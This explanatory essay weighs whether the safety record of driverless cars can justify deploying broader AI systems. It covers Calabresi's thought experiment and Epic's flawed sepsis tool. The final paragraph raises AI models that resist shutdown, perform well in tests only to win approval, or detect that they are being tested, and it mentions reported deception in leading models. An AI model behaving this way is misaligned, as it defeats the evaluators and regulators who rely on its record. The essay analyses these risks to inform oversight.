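The legal scholar Guido Calabresi used to ask first-year law students whether they would accept a god's gift that made life more pleasant but killed a thousand young people a year. When nearly all refused, he asked how the gift differed from the car. Supporters of driverless cars can reply that people judge new dangers more harshly than old ones, and that this bias prolongs the deaths caused by human drivers. But the students may have been right to refuse, and the mistake may have been to accept cars with so few safeguards. In either case, pedestrians are exposed to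 a risk they never agreed to.

Extending the argument to other services requires figures on the outcomes when people do the job and when machines do it. Those figures exist for driving, although they took years to collect. There are none for driverless tractors, so nobody can say how many deaths delaying their use in California's fields causes or prevents.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Driving is one bounded task. A trip has a beginning and an end, the company chooses the streets, and the car can usually stop when it is unsure. An AI system that helps run a hospital might schedule staff, summarize records and recommend treatment on the same day, with no defined limits on where it is allowed to work. Good results on the road therefore don't show that regulators could test such a system as thoroughly. Driving is harder in one respect, because a car has to react within a second, while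 a hospital can often have someone check a recommendation before acting on it. That could make it tempting to hand over such work sooner.

Failures on the road are also unusually visible. People film a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance, and everyone can see whose car it is. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrast this with social media, where researchers still argue about which harms the software causes. They also describe a tool from the health software company Epic meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, a failure rate that a city would notice very quickly in its robotaxis.

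The machines on roads and farms also have no aims beyond their task. A Waymo doesn't try to avoid being switched off, and its software doesn't drive well in a simulation to win a permit. Regulators can therefore treat a repeated mistake as a defect and a clean record as evidence of safety. But developers have observed some deceptive behavior in leading AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem and expect any system to prove itself on less important work first. The AI Futures Project doubts that controls are enough unless the AI shares people's goals. A good record on less important work would be much weaker evidence of safety if the system could tell it was being tested, and 271 million driverless miles don't show whether such a system could.
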